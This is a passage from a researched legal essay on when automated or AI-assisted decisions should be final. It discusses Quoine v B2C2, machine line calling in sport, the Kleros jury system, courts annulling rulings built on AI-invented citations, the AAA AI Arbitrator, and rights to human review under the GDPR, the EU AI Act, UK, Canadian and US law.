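Giving investors their money back was a defensible result, but the fork was a poor way to decide a dispute. Nobody had to hear the taker's side, and no rule set out which losses would qualify for a rescue. In November 2017 a user accidentally disabled shared code and froze more than 500,000 ether belonging to other people. The owners also asked for a rescue but never got one.

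Later ventures were more careful. Hinkes describes one, MetaCartel Ventures, that registered as a company and had its members promise, as far as the law allowed, not to sue over the code's results. But it treated "exceptional" results as errors, to be settled through an internal disputes procedure. Hinkes doubts that any such promise can keep every case out of court, though it can make suing less worthwhile.

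### Two programs trade at 250 times the market price

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore on which a firm called B2C2 traded by computer. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) sets out how their programs came to make a deal that no person would have made:

1. Quoine had a program that copied prices from other exchanges and used them to place most of the offers on its own. On 13 April 2017 staff changed some passwords but forgot to update the program, which stopped placing offers to trade ether for bitcoin. The alert that should have warned them was switched off.
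2. Over the next six days, the existing offers gradually ran out.
3. On 19 April, with few offers left to calculate prices from, the exchange's software concluded that two customers could no longer repay ether they had borrowed. It automatically placed orders to buy ether for them at the best price available.
4. B2C2's program was also short of offers to work from, so it used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had included that price to keep the program running.
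5. The exchange matched the orders.

B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, or about 10 bitcoin per ether. This was roughly 250 times the market price of about 0.04 bitcoin, at which the ether would have fetched about 12 bitcoin in total. One of the customers, Pulsar, had only about 13.5 bitcoin, but the exchange had "sold" some 3,000 on its behalf without checking its balance.

Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Under the exchange's terms, a filled order was "irreversible" once Quoine had notified the user. Quoine argued that this bound its customers but not itself. It also relied on a risk statement on its website, which let it cancel trades made at an "aberrant value". The court held that the clause bound Quoine too, and that Quoine could not add a new term by uploading a document without telling users that it changed their contract. The prices weren't "aberrant"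 in the statement's sense anyway, because each program had placed the order its programmers intended in those conditions.

Quoine's other main defence was mistake. A contract can fail if one side is wrong about a basic term and the other side knows it. In an earlier Singapore case, buyers ordered laser printers that a website had listed at S$66 instead of S$3,854. The court found that they had known the price was a mistake, so they could not enforce the sale. But B2C2's trades went through around midnight, and nobody on either side knew about them until later.

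Four of the five judges considered what the programmer, Boonen, had known. Both programs were deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), so the judges could trace B2C2's price back to him. They asked whether, at any time from when he wrote the fallback price until the trades, he had known or should have known that only someone making a mistake would accept it, and whether he had meant to take advantage. They decided that he had not. He had lowered the price twice, had wanted mainly to protect B2C2 and keep its program running, and had not thought in detail about how anyone might end up paying it. The judges also held that the customers' mistake was to assume that the exchange would work properly, which was not a mistake about a term of the trades.

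Jonathan Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, dissented. He would have asked whether any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have seen at once that something had gone fundamentally wrong. B2C2 clearly had, since it emailed Quoine at 6:15 the next morning with the subject "Major Quoine database breakdown". "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", Mance wrote, and people who use them have not agreed to be bound by every malfunction. He would have let Quoine undo the trades because that would not have harmed anyone else. Trades can be hard to undo without harming others, however. B2C2's program, for example, had already resold nearly a third of the bitcoin on other exchanges.

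The majority's approach holds professional traders to the terms they chose, but it makes the profit from a freak price safer when the programmer has given such prices less thought, although a court can still ask what the programmer ought to have realised. Mance's test is easy to apply when a price is 250 times the market price, but not when it is three times, because that price might reflect either a fault or a real panic. The test would also give traders who lost money a reason to sue after every crash.

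A limit agreed in advance avoids much of this trouble. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, some American shares briefly traded at absurd prices. Exchanges afterwards cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those just before the crash. They chose the 60% figure only after the event, so traders could not have known which trades would stand. Regulators later approved thresholds fixed beforehand. English contracts often make a valuer's figure binding except for "manifest error", a mistake so obvious that nobody could reasonably dispute it, and a similar clause would probably have protected Quoine.

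The majority's method also depends on tracing a price to a person. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law on Unilateral Mistakes in Singapore* asks whose knowledge should count when the trading program is an AI system with output its makers can't predict. If a learned model had arrived at the price of 10 bitcoin by itself, the programmers might have had no relevant knowledge for the court to examine. Mance's test would still work, because it concerns what a trader would have thought of the deal.

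### Line calls and strike zones

Professional athletes routinely accept machine decisions. In 2025, Wimbledon replaced its line judges with electronic line calling, in which cameras track the ball and a recorded voice calls "out". Players can't challenge the calls. The system decides a very narrow question, because a ball is in if it touches any part of the line.

The software's result is still an estimate. In the 2007 Wimbledon men's final, when the tournament used ball-tracking technology only for challenges, the system showed one of Rafael Nadal's shots touching the line by 1 mm. Its maker gave the average error as 3.6 mm. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans argued the following year that broadcasters should show the margin of error instead of presenting the picture as fact. But errors that small are about as likely to help one player as the other, and most players would rather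 have a quick answer than a long argument.

A larger failure occurred on 6 July 2025, when Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova was one point from winning a game against Sonay Kartal on Centre Court. Kartal hit a ball clearly long, but the system made no call. Operators had mistakenly switched off the tracking on part of the court, and nobody had told the umpire, who ordered the players to replay the point. Kartal won the game, though Pavlyuchenkova won the match. The system announces only balls that are out, so silence normally means that a ball is in, but it can also mean that the system has been off for several minutes.

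Wimbledon then removed the operators' ability to switch off the tracking manually. Its rules already required the umpire to make any call the system missed, or to have the point replayed if unable to. Two days later the system called a fault in the middle of a rally, after a forehand by Taylor Fritz had landed well inside the court. This time the error was audible, and the umpire stopped play and had the point replayed.

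Under the challenge system that Major League Baseball adopted for the 2026 season, an umpire first calls each pitch a ball or a strike. The batter, pitcher or catcher can immediately challenge the call, and the camera system's result is final. Each team starts with two challenges and keeps any that succeed. In trials during spring training in 2025, teams made about four challenges a game and won just over half. The league had also tested full automation in the minor leagues, but players preferred the challenge system. If the cameras fail, the game can continue with the umpire's original call.

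Baseball first had to define the strike zone more precisely. The traditional zone depends on the position of the shoulders, trousers and knees as the batter prepares to swing, which leaves room for judgement. The automated zone runs from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's standing height, so for someone six feet tall it is always between 19.4 and 38.5 inches above the ground, even if they crouch. The machine applies this rule very accurately, but the rule differs slightly from the one umpires used to apply.

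### Bringing jurors back

Some agreements can't be reduced to a measurement. Suppose a shop owner puts $1,000 in a smart contract to pay for a website, and then complains that the site is badly made. The program can release the money or return it, but it can't judge the work.

Kleros, a service that began operating on Ethereum in 2018, supplies human jurors for such disputes. The parties name it in their smart contract. People who want to serve deposit Kleros tokens, and the software selects jurors from among them at random, with larger deposits giving a better chance of selection. The jurors read the evidence and vote, and the smart contract pays the winner. The first jury typically has three members, and a party can pay to appeal to a jury of seven, then one of 15.

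Kleros pays jurors who vote with the majority and takes part of the deposit from those who don't. The idea is that jurors who can't coordinate will expect one another to choose the right answer, and so will choose it themselves. But the payments reward agreement, which isn't always the same thing. Suppose a juror gains $10 for voting with the majority and loses $20 otherwise. She thinks the designer should win, but puts the chance that the majority will agree at only 30%:

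Vote for the designer: 0.3 × $10 − 0.7 × $20 = −$11

Vote for the shop owner: 0.7 × $10 − 0.3 × $20 = +$1

If she cares only about money, she votes against her own view. The possibility of appeal to a larger jury gives her some reason to vote honestly, because that jury might side with her, but it may share the same popular misconception.

Courts can also enforce the result. In a Mexican lease dispute, an arbitrator put the question to Kleros's jurors and adopted their answer in a formal award, which a court in Jalisco enforced in 2021. The landlord could then use the state's powers against the tenant, which no smart contract could have provided.

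### When agreed finality works

Consent matters most when people understand what they are giving up and could go elsewhere. B2C2 and Quoine were professionals, but even so, Pulsar's co-founder told the trial court that his firm had never contemplated trading at prices so far from the market. Someone who agrees that trades are irreversible hasn't clearly agreed to a trade that only a broken exchange could produce. Ruiz has even less choice than those firms. If the city added a box to its form saying that she accepts the program's result, she would have to tick it or go without the grant.

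It also helps if the agreement settles only one small question. Before the web, companies that exchanged orders by computer often promised not to dispute a contract merely because they had made it electronically. Hinkes found little evidence that courts overturned such promises. The companies could still dispute everything else, including the quality of the goods.

The parties need a way to tell when the system has failed. A tennis crowd can see a ball land well out, but nobody at Quoine noticed for six days that its program had stopped placing offers. An alarm for missing output would help in both cases, since silence is easy to mistake for normal operation.

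Finally, the loss should be small, or there should be time to reverse it. The umpire can replay a point, and The DAO's investors got their money back only because its rules delayed the taker for weeks. An exchange could impose a shorter delay, such as a one-day hold on any trade at more than ten times the recent price. Few honest traders would mind, because they almost never deal at such prices. Freak trades matter even if each firm is as likely to gain from one as to lose, because a firm with 13.5 bitcoin can't pay 3,000.

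A $400 heating grant is a larger stake than it looks by that standard, because even if the city pays Ruiz in May, she will still have spent January without heat.

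## When has a judge or arbitrator handed too much to a machine?

B2C2 and Quoine had at least agreed to trade through software. People who go to court, or who choose an arbitrator (a private judge whose decision binds them), expect a person to decide. If that person lets a language model decide the case and signs the result, the parties have not agreed to this and may never find out.

Under an old legal rule, *delegatus non potest delegare*, someone entrusted with a power may not pass it on. The rule has always allowed judges to have help, such as from clerks who look up cases and often assist with drafting. Courts therefore had to decide how much help was too much long before chatbots existed.

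### The assistant who wrote the first draft

In 1999 Peter Reynolds, a South African attorney with some forty years' experience, arbitrated a dispute over the sale of a pharmaceutical benefits business worth roughly R49 million. The parties agreed that he could have an assistant, Dario Milo, who would charge R300 an hour. After their claims failed, the sellers saw from the fee schedules how much Milo had done. He had taken notes at the hearing, discussed the merits with Reynolds and written the first draft of the award. The sellers asked the courts to set the award aside, arguing that Milo, not Reynolds, had decided the case.

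South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal also ruled against the sellers in *Total Support Management (Pty) Ltd and Another v Diversified Health Systems* (2002). It held that an arbitrator must decide personally unless the parties agree otherwise. The question was "whether the arbitrator exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues". Reynolds, the arbitrator, said in a sworn statement that Milo had known his views on the issues and the likely result before starting the draft. Reynolds said he had disagreed with parts of the draft, disliked its structure and spent 15 hours considering and rewriting it. The fee schedule supported his account, and the sellers had no evidence to the contrary.

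The court did find that Reynolds had made a serious mistake. He thought neither side was relying on one of the conditions for a payment, although the sellers had never conceded it. The mistake apparently cost them about R1.8 million in interest that the buyer admitted owing, but the award stood. By agreeing that there would be no appeal, the sellers had accepted the risk that their arbitrator would be wrong, but not the risk that someone else would decide the dispute.

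French courts also allow arbitrators a good deal of help. In one case described by the law firm Singleton, the courts held that a tribunal's secretary could draft the award, as long as the arbitrators corrected and approved it.

Two facts about the South African case matter for what came later. Reynolds had formed his views before he saw a draft. The sellers could bring their challenge only because Milo billed by the hour, which a language model doesn't do.

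### An award built on invented cases

On 22 April 2026 a Montreal judge annulled an arbitral award because the arbitrator had relied on authorities invented by AI. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* calls it the first publicly reported case of its kind. In the case, the Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), a care provider called Osman wanted about C$1.2 million from a public health authority for the period before its first client arrived, when it said it had beds available.

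The authority gave its final refusal in November 2021. Under the agreement governing their dealings, Osman then had 90 days to send a written notice of disagreement, but its trade association, ARIHQ, did not send one until August 2024. The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, held a half-day hearing in July 2025 and dismissed the claim a month later because the notice was late.

Jeanniot cited five authorities for enforcing the deadline, and none of them existed. One was an article attributed to a real legal scholar, but nobody could find it. Three were court judgments whose reference numbers led to unrelated cases. The fifth was an arbitral award that had supposedly upheld a 30-day limit in a contract, but the closest real match was a labour tribunal's decision about a 30-day limit in a statute.

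Osman and ARIHQ first argued that the deadline was illegal, because Quebec law forbids contracts from changing the time limits for bringing a claim. Judge Martin Sheehan rejected this argument because a Quebec court can annul an award only on the grounds listed in the province's Code of Civil Procedure, and an error of law isn't one of them. Even a mistake about a rule of public policy isn't enough to annul an award unless the outcome itself conflicts with fundamental principles, which this outcome did not. Quebec's Court of Appeal had already enforced a 120-day notice requirement against a building contractor, so Jeanniot could have cited a real case for much the same result.

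Their argument about AI succeeded because the Code does allow annulment when the arbitrator has not followed the agreed procedure. The parties had to choose from a list of ten arbitrators, and Sheehan held that they were entitled to a decision by the one they chose. He also relied on the secrecy of an arbitrator's deliberations and on the value of writing reasons, since people often discover that a first impression is wrong only when they try to justify it. An arbitrator who remains responsible for the reasoning may still use clerks, researchers and translators.

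The health authority objected that no expert had shown that the arbitrator, Jeanniot, used AI. Sheehan replied that he needed only to find it more likely than not. Every authority behind Jeanniot's own reasoning was fictitious, so Sheehan considered it inevitable to conclude that Jeanniot had delegated his power to decide. The health authority also cited rulings on Chinook, a spreadsheet tool that Canadian immigration officers use to view applications. Sheehan said those cases were different because the evidence in them showed that the officers had made the decisions.

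Sheehan limited his ruling. An award may survive false references or AI drafting if the arbitrator used AI only slightly or on a minor point. A court must consider how serious the breach was and how far it affected the award. A court that can review whether a decision was right, as on an appeal, might uphold a correct decision despite the breach. Sheehan annulled this award because the invented cases were central to it, and a party could reasonably believe that proper research would have changed Jeanniot's mind. He gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator.

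Mayer Brown reports that Jeanniot later gave Global Arbitration Review a different account. He said that he had written the award himself from his own assessment of the facts and the contract, then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities, which he did not check. If that is true, he made the decision himself rather than delegating it, but cited cases he had never read to support it.

The annulment is defensible on either account, because an arbitrator who looks for real cases may find one that supports the opposite result. But Sheehan inferred the delegation from the false citations, and that inference is weaker than he made it sound. False citations prove that nobody checked them, but the arbitrator may still have chosen the result.

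Courts elsewhere may still follow him. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* notes that the Quebec ground closely resembles one in the New York Convention, the treaty under which courts enforce foreign arbitral awards. Most courts that apply the treaty require a substantial defect or some effect on the award. Mayer Brown expects that a challenge in England could fail if the result would have been the same without the false cases.

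### Eleven errors in a South African judgment

In May 2026, three weeks after the Quebec ruling, a similar problem came before three judges in Johannesburg. A divorced father wanted to move two children from a private school to a cheaper public one. An acting judge, a lawyer serving temporarily as a judge, refused and later ordered that the children stay where they were while the father tried to appeal. The father also appealed against the later order. Shortly before the hearing, his lawyers listed 11 discrepancies in the judgment behind that order.

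The High Court of South Africa's *FJL v TGO* (2026) lists the false references in a 12-row table. Most rows concern real cases with the wrong reference, or quotations stitched together from different judgments. The acting judge had also cited a case that did not exist, "Lubbe v Volkswagon SA", in five paragraphs. He had credited some of the false references to the mother's barrister, but both sides agreed that they hadn't come from her.

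On 31 July all three judges dismissed the father's appeal. Two thought the order was correct and expressly declined to discuss AI. The third, Ingrid Opperman, wrote separately that AI was the most plausible explanation for the Lubbe case, but she made no finding that the acting judge had used it. He had not yet had a chance to explain, and she thought it would be improper to ask him in private.

She relied on section 34 of South Africa's constitution, which gives everyone the right to have a legal dispute decided "by the application of law" in a fair public hearing. She argued that an invented case isn't law because nobody else can find and check it. A judgment must also reflect the judge's considered view. If she had been able to conclude that a machine was the true decision-maker, she would have held that the acting judge had infringed the father's right. Instead, she reconsidered the order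 using real cases and reached the same result.

She also decided to refer the acting judge to the Legal Practice Council, which regulates lawyers. South African law is unclear on how the body that disciplines judges should deal with an acting judge whose term has ended, but the Council retains its power over any practising lawyer.

Milo, the assistant from 1999, now helps lead a law firm's AI disputes unit. In *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, Milo (2026) calls Opperman's judgment the leading discussion of the subject in the common law world. It may well be the fullest, but it is the opinion of one judge on a question her two colleagues thought they did not need to decide, and it describes how she would have ruled if she had found different facts.

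India's Supreme Court had gone much further earlier in July, in a ruling that Opperman quotes. It held that a decision based on fake precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law", even if the precedents did not affect the outcome. This rule is easy to apply and gives judges a strong reason to check their citations. But it harms the winning party, who may have had nothing to do with the fake case. Applied in Johannesburg, the rule could have put the children's schooling in doubt halfway through the year because of someone else's carelessness.

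Opperman's remedy seems fairer, because the father got a decision based on real law and the mother didn't have to start over. Sheehan couldn't do the same in Quebec because a court reviewing an arbitral award isn't allowed to decide the merits. The parties had to start over with another arbitrator.

### The AI Arbitrator

Parties to an arbitration can also agree to let software do much of the work. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit body that runs arbitrations, offers the AI Arbitrator, though a human arbitrator signs every award. The service became available on 3 November 2025, according to the AAA's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). Some accounts date its launch to September 2025, when the AAA announced it.

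At first it took only construction disputes between two parties who relied on documents and called no witnesses. It now takes similar commercial disputes too. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* and National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) describe the process, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Both parties agree to use the service. If either refuses, they have an ordinary arbitration.
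2. The claimant uploads its arguments, evidence and legal authorities, and the other side responds. The software summarises what each has submitted, and they correct the summaries.
3. The association assigns a human arbitrator, to whom either party may object.
4. The software produces a summary of the whole case, with a timeline and the main issues. The parties comment on it.
5. The arbitrator reads the summary and comments, and edits the list of issues.
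6. The software analyses each issue. The arbitrator gives feedback, and the software drafts an award.
7. The arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it if necessary, and signs it.

The parties see the summaries but never the software's analysis of the issues or its draft award, so they can't tell how much the arbitrator changed.

The association trained the system on more than 1,500 of its past construction awards. It developed the system with QuantumBlack, part of the consultancy McKinsey, according to Akin Gump's *International Arbitration*. A sceptical commentary from ACR-GNY, a New York dispute resolution group, argues that the association should disclose how it made sure those awards were well reasoned and balanced. If past arbitrators had tended to side with builders over their customers, for example, the system could have learned to do the same.

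The American Arbitration Association estimates that the service cuts costs by 35–45% and reaches a result 20–25% sooner. Its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* gave very similar figures in October 2025, before the service opened, and attributed them to "early testing". The estimates are therefore better read as a forecast than as a record of real cases. The association doesn't appear to have published how many cases the service has decided, or how often arbitrators reject the draft's result.

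The second number matters more because it would help show whether the arbitrators are deciding anything. ACR-GNY warns in its commentary that a thorough human review might cancel most of the saving. Suppose a case normally takes an arbitrator 30 hours: 12 for reading, 8 for working out the issues and 10 for writing. If the software did all the writing, the arbitrator would save a third of the time. A saving of 45% is 13.5 hours, so at least 3.5 hours would have to come from reading or thinking, even if checking the draft took no time. The association's figure may include other costs, so this doesn't show that its arbitrators cut corners, but a large saving could mean that arbitrators are spending less time reading or thinking.

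Much of the Quebec objection does not apply here, because these parties know and accept that software will draft the award. But they also agreed that a person would decide. The association promises "100% Human Judgment" and says that the arbitrator is responsible for catching the software's errors. An arbitrator who signed the draft without reading it would break that promise, just as Reynolds would have if he had signed Milo's draft unread. The order of work is also less reassuring than in 1999, when Reynolds told Milo what he thought before Milo wrote. The AI Arbitrator offers its analysis first, which makes automation bias more likely.

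In March 2026 the American Arbitration Association (2026) added a Resolution Simulator, which lets one party submit its case and receive a non-binding decision based on the same reasoning. This could help people settle or drop a hopeless claim. It might also let a company that arbitrates often rewrite its submissions until the simulated decision favors it, then use them in a real case. The other side can do the same, but a small builder with one dispute has less reason to learn how.

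### A correct draft, signed unread

An arbitrator who uploads a file to a program, receives an excellent draft with accurate citations, and signs it after five minutes has let a machine decide, but is unlikely to get caught. Another arbitrator who studies the file for ten hours and reaches a decision before asking a program for supporting cases has made their own decision. If they carelessly include two cases that don't exist, though, they are likely to get caught.

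Invented cases are useful evidence for now because they are easy to check, but they show careless use of AI rather than the delegation of judgement itself. As the software improves, it will invent cases less often.

*LaPaglia v Valve* shows how hard it is to challenge a decision for AI use without direct evidence. John LaPaglia lost an arbitration against Valve, which runs the Steam video game store, and in April 2025 asked a federal court in California to set the award aside, alleging that the arbitrator had outsourced the decision to AI. His petition said that the arbitrator had issued the 29-page award about two weeks after the last brief, over the holidays, and had told the parties that he used ChatGPT to write a short article. It also said that the award contained facts that nobody had presented at the hearing. LaPaglia's side had also asked ChatGPT whether a passage looked machine-written,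 and the answer was yes.

That last item is very weak evidence, because chatbots are unreliable at recognising machine-written text. A fast award isn't proof either, since some arbitrators write quickly. The claim about facts from outside the record is stronger, although people misremember evidence too. No court appears to have ruled on whether the arbitrator used AI. If Mayer Brown is right that the Quebec annulment was the first, the petition can't have succeeded on that ground before then.

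In October 2025 two American federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, acknowledged that members of their staff had used AI on court orders issued with serious errors. Lawyers had noticed the errors, and the judges had withdrawn the orders. Both judges said the drafts had not gone through their usual checks. If the drafts had been accurate, probably nobody outside the judges' offices would have known about the AI use.

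Disclosure is the easiest remedy. An arbitrator could tell the parties which tools they intend to use and for what, and the parties could object. Mayer Brown recommends having that discussion early in each dispute. It would have helped in Quebec, where Jeanniot's tool came as a surprise. But a disclosure as general as "I used AI to help with drafting" doesn't show whether the arbitrator only corrected the grammar or signed whatever the tool produced.

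Logs reveal more, and Mayer Brown also advises arbitrators to keep a clear record of how they used AI. A system could record when the arbitrator opened each exhibit, what they asked the program and what they changed in its draft, much as the fee schedules did for Reynolds. But logs expose deliberations that the law keeps secret. An institution could hold them under seal and release them only to a court that had good reason to suspect delegation. Even then, an arbitrator may open an exhibit without reading it, and one who knows about the log can change a few adjectives to appear to have revised the draft.

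The most promising test is to have the arbitrator write down a provisional result and the main reasons for it before seeing the software's draft. A page would be enough. The experiments on human review described earlier give some support to committing to an answer first, as does Sheehan's point about writing reasons. The arbitrator could still change their mind but would have to explain why. If the note said that the builder should win and the award went to the customer without explanation, a court could examine the discrepancy. A lazy arbitrator could still write a vague note, and the extra work would reduce the promised saving.

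The AAA could also test its arbitrators outside live cases by giving them drafts based on closed disputes, planting a misread contract clause in some, and publishing how many of these errors the arbitrators caught. The results would be better evidence of whether people are deciding than any assurance that a human is in charge.

### What judges may now do, and Estonia's "robot judge"

Official guidance generally lets judges use AI as an assistant. In 2023 Colin Birss, an English appeal judge, said he had used ChatGPT to summarise an area of law for a judgment, and called it "jolly useful". Under England's guidance, most recently updated in October 2025, judges are personally responsible for everything issued in their name and must keep confidential information out of public AI tools. Under the first version, from 2023, judges did not generally have to describe the preparatory work behind a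 judgment, so a litigant in England may never learn that the judge used AI.

Opperman compared Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States, and concluded that judges there may generally use AI for summaries, research, editing, administration and "drafting support" if they check the output, but may not let it decide. South Africa has no guidelines yet, but its judges resolved at a 2026 conference to adopt a policy that separates administrative from judicial uses, and to begin with tasks such as transcription, translation and summarising documents.

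"Drafting support" is ambiguous because it could mean tidying a paragraph or writing the whole analysis. Canada's guidance is also unclear about drafting. The Canadian Judicial Council states that no judge may delegate the power to decide to an assistant or a computer program, however capable. Sheehan took this as a clear ban on delegating the *drafting* of a decision, but the passage he quoted covers only decision-making. Under the South African test from 2002, a judge who had already decided a case could ask a program for a full draft and then rework it, but Sheehan's reading might forbid this.

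In 2022 Estonia's justice ministry denied that it was developing an AI judge to replace human judges, either for small claims or for other cases. Wired had reported in March 2019 that the ministry had asked the government's chief data officer to design a "robot judge" for disputes over less than €7,000, with an appeal to a human judge. Many later articles and talks described the system as finished or nearly finished.

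The ministry did want to automate procedural steps, including some in its payment order procedure. Creditors use this procedure to ask for a court order against someone who owes them money. If the debtor objects, the creditor has to pursue the claim in ordinary proceedings, so even a fully automatic version would settle only debts to which nobody had objected. That is far less than judging a dispute, though Robodebt showed that people who don't reply to a demand may not owe the money.

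## When does the law entitle a person to a human decision?

The law seldom guarantees that a human will make the initial decision. The European Union and Britain mostly let a person ask for a human to step in after software has decided alone. Canada tells its federal departments to have a human make the most serious decisions. US law gives no general right to a human decision, but it requires the government to follow a fair procedure before taking away someone's liberty or property.

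Suppose, in a variation on Ana Ruiz's case, that the city pays her $400 heating grant in five monthly instalments of $80. In January the program receives the mistyped wage record of $2,800 and recommends stopping the payments. A clerk opens the recommendation and presses "confirm" 20 seconds later, without looking at Ruiz's pay slips. In several of these legal systems, Ruiz's rights depend on whether the clerk's confirmation counts as a human decision.

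### Article 22 and its exceptions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still fully automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person can obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the result.

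The second exception, which matters most for benefits, lets a parliament authorise fully automated refusals as long as the law includes suitable safeguards. Germany's social code, for example, lets agencies issue decisions entirely by machine if nothing about the case calls for an official. A claimant there may therefore deal with an official only after the refusal.

The leading case on Article 22 is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as SCHUFA, decided by the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU). A lender refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it gave her a score and a rough outline of its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. SCHUFA also argued that it made no decisions itself, because its clients chose whom to lend to.

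The court disagreed. The referring German court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan to a consumer with a low score. If a third party "draws strongly" on a score in this way, producing the score is itself the automated decision. Otherwise nobody would have to explain the refusal, since the agency would not count as the decision-maker and the bank generally would not know how the agency had calculated the score.

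The CJEU also held that Article 22 is a prohibition that applies whether or not the person invokes it. An agency that automates decisions without a valid exception therefore breaks the law even if no one complains. The court left the German judges to decide whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring, and did not say how heavily a third party must rely on a score before the rule applies.

A second ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), addressed in February 2025 what explanation a person is owed. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how the system had used her data to reach its result. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a complex formula would not. If the company claimed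 trade secrecy, it had to show the information to a regulator or court, which would decide how much she could see.

If the city gave Ruiz an explanation like that, telling her that the payments would have continued had her wages been $1,800, she would spot the payroll error immediately. But the GDPR clearly guarantees this explanation only for decisions that fall under Article 22, so the clerk's 20-second review could also deprive her of the right to it.

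In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a wider simplification of digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the new wording would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that a draft by the member states no longer included the change. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, and the summary in Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) mentions no change to Article 22. The original article is still the law. Negotiations can start only when the European Parliament has its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

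### The AI Act's duties and their new dates

The EU's 2024 AI Act sets special requirements for "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke essential benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* page says that overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must normally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it.

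Article 14 imposes a duty about how systems are designed, so it doesn't entitle Ruiz to a more careful review by the clerk. Article 86 directly entitles a person seriously affected by a decision to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page. It covers decisions made "on the basis of" the system's output, so it would apply to Ruiz even though a clerk was involved. But it would not give her a right to a new decision. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, has published an argument that Article 86 may add little in practice to the GDPR's right, though the GDPR's right is weakest in cases like hers, where a human has nominally taken part.

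The Act may not cover the city's program. It defines an AI system as one that "infers" how to produce its outputs, as reprinted in SpringLex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, and its preamble excludes systems that only execute rules written by people. A program that compares wages with a $2,000 limit would probably fall outside the Act, and so would Robodebt's averaging.

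The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July 2026, postponed most duties on high-risk systems nine days before they were due to begin, because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. For benefits systems and others on the same list, these duties, including Article 14, will now apply from 2 December 2027. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make systems already in use comply.

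The right to an explanation under Article 86 formally applies already. The article was not postponed, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 did not change. But the article that determines which systems count as high-risk does not apply until December 2027, and the grace period for older systems seems to cover the whole Act. An agency could therefore refuse a request today with a respectable legal argument. The duty to tell people that a high-risk system is being used on them has also moved to December 2027, so for now many people who might ask for an explanation won't know that such a system was involved.

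### Britain's looser rule

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Since February 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations have no longer needed one of the three exceptions for most fully automated decisions. They can rely on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data. The stricter approach still applies to decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. A city could therefore automate a heating grant based on income more easily than a disability benefit.

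The Act kept the safeguards that apply after a decision. An organisation must tell the person about the decision, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention if they ask for it. In effect, Britain stopped forbidding most of these decisions in advance and now relies on correcting them when people ask.

The Act also defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, and anyone applying that test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. A twenty-second review without looking at the evidence would be hard to defend as meaningful. But ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement, so a future government could weaken the test without a new Act.

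### Canada's two highest levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the federal Treasury Board issued in 2019 and has revised several times, sets its requirements according to how serious a decision's effects could be. A department answers a questionnaire about its system, and the answers determine an impact level from I to IV. Software may decide alone at levels I and II, where effects are minor or moderate and usually reversible. A human must make the final decision at levels III and IV, where effects are serious and hard or impossible to reverse.

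The directive also covers systems that only assist an official, whether they use fixed rules or machine learning. Departments must publish their assessments, explain decisions to the people affected and tell them how to challenge the result. The directive therefore covers many cases that European law misses, including those where a clerk agrees with a program's recommendation.

However, the directive is an instruction from the government to its own departments, not a right that Parliament has given to citizens. It doesn't bind provinces or cities, which run most Canadian welfare programs. The level also depends on a department's own answers to questions about its project. Even the strictest rule requires only that a human make the final decision, and a clerk who presses "confirm" arguably meets that requirement.

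### Due process in the United States

The US Constitution forbids government to take life, liberty or property without "due process of law". In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their payments, with an impartial decision-maker who gives reasons. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, it allowed the government to stop disability benefits first and hold the hearing afterwards. It told courts to weigh what the person stands to lose, how far an extra safeguard would reduce the risk of error, and the burden that safeguard would place on the government.

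The test is roughly a cost-benefit calculation. Suppose a phone call to the employer costs the city $10 and a wrongful stop does $400 worth of harm. The call is worth making if it prevents a wrongful stop more than once in every 40 calls (10 / 400 = 2.5%). But to argue this, a claimant needs to know how often the program is wrong, and usually only the agency could find out.

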